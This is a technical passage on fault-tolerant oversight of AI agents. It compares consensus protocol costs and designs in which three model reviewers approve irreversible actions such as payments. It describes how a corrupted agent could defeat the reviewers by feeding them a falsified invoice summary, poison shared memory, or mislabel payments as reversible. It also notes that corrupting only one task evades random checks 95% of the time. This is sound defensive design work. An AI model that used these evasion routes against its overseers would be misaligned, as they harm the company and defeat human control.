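If 1,000 components vote on a request using PBFT, they send 1,998,000 messages. With HotStuff, in which votes go through a leader, they send 6,993. At 200 bytes per message, that is about 400 megabytes for PBFT and 1.4 for HotStuff. If checking each message takes 50 microseconds, the components together spend about 100 seconds of processor time on one decision with PBFT and 0.35 seconds with HotStuff. Smaller groups avoid most of this work, since four components running PBFT send only 24 messages.

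The delay depends mainly on distance. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a message needs at least 100 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway around the Earth. For a message inside one data centre, 0.1 milliseconds is a reasonable illustrative figure. The table multiplies these times by the number of message delays in each protocol.

| Protocol | Across half the Earth | One data centre |
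|---|---:|---:|
| PBFT, three message delays | 0.3 s | 0.3 ms |
| HotStuff, seven message delays | 0.7 s | 0.7 ms |
| Deterministic synchronous protocol for 333 faults, 334 rounds | 33 s | 33 ms |

The last row is optimistic, because a protocol such as Dolev–Strong must wait for the full delay limit in every round, rather than the usual delay. With a limit of one second, 334 rounds take more than five and a half minutes. A protocol that stops early, however, needs only two rounds if nothing fails.

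How often the replicas have to agree also matters. With replicas on opposite sides of the Earth, agreeing once per answer adds 0.3 seconds, which users would hardly notice if the model takes ten seconds to write the answer. Agreeing on each token of a 1,000-token answer would add five minutes. If the replicas were all in one data centre, agreeing on each token would add only 0.3 seconds in total, but they would share a building, a power supply and probably the same operators.

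### Replicating everything, or only what can't be undone

Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 tasks a day, each task takes 50 model calls, and one task in five ends in an irreversible action, such as a payment. Suppose also that the company wants to tolerate one faulty replica.

Without replication, the agents make five million calls a day. The company could replicate every call, or it could have three different models review only the 20,000 irreversible actions. If each reviewer needs five calls to read the evidence and decide, a review takes 15 calls. An action goes ahead if two of the three reviewers approve it.

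| Design | Model calls per day | Extra computation |
|---|---:|---:|
| No replication | 5 million | None |
| Every call, four replicas | 20 million | 300% |
| Every call, three execution replicas | 15 million | 200% |
| Every call, two replicas and a spare that wakes 1% of the time | 10.05 million | 101% |
| Irreversible actions only, three reviewers | 5.3 million | 6% |

The selective design also causes less delay if the replicas are far apart. Suppose each call takes two seconds, so an ordinary task of 50 calls takes 100 seconds. If the replicas are half the Earth apart, agreeing after every call adds 15 seconds to each task. Agreeing only on the final action adds 0.3 seconds, plus about ten seconds while the reviewers work in parallel, and only one task in five needs this agreement and review.

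Ordinary software, rather than the agents, has to decide which actions need a review, because a corrupted agent could label a payment as reversible to avoid one. The software that makes payments should therefore refuse any request without signed approvals from two reviewers. The same rule should cover messages to outsiders, because nobody can take back a secret once it has been sent.

### When unprotected work feeds protected decisions

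The argument for the selective design is that agents need to agree only on what they share. One agent's bad draft or failed search harms nobody until someone acts on it, so the company can use replicas only for payments, deletions and changes to shared records.

But those actions depend on the unprotected work. Suppose a corrupted agent reads an invoice, replaces the supplier's account number with an attacker's, and passes a summary to the three reviewers. All three are honest, but they receive the same false summary, so they all approve the payment, just as the three flight computers agreed on a reading from a broken altitude sensor.

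How serious this is depends on whether the reviewers can check the agent's work with less computation than it takes to repeat it. They can easily check an account number if they can see the original invoice and the supplier's signed record, but a recommendation based on hundreds of documents is harder to check. If the three reviewers had to repeat all 50 calls before each irreversible action, the extra computation would rise from 6% to 60%.

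Shared memory makes the problem worse, because a false note saved by one harmless-looking task can mislead thousands of later tasks. The company should therefore treat each saved note as a shared decision. If every task saves one note and each note gets the same 15-call review, the reviews add another 30%.

Random checks can cover some of the remaining work. Repeating 5% of all tasks adds about 5% to the computation. An agent that corrupts all 100 of its tasks in a day has a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection, but one that corrupts a single task has a 95% chance.

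The reviews of payments and notes and the random checks together add about 41%, while replicating every call would add at least 101%. The selective design is therefore the better choice for this company, as long as its reviewers can check most claims against original sources. If they had to repeat the whole task for every payment, the total would be about 95%, nearly as much as replicating every call.
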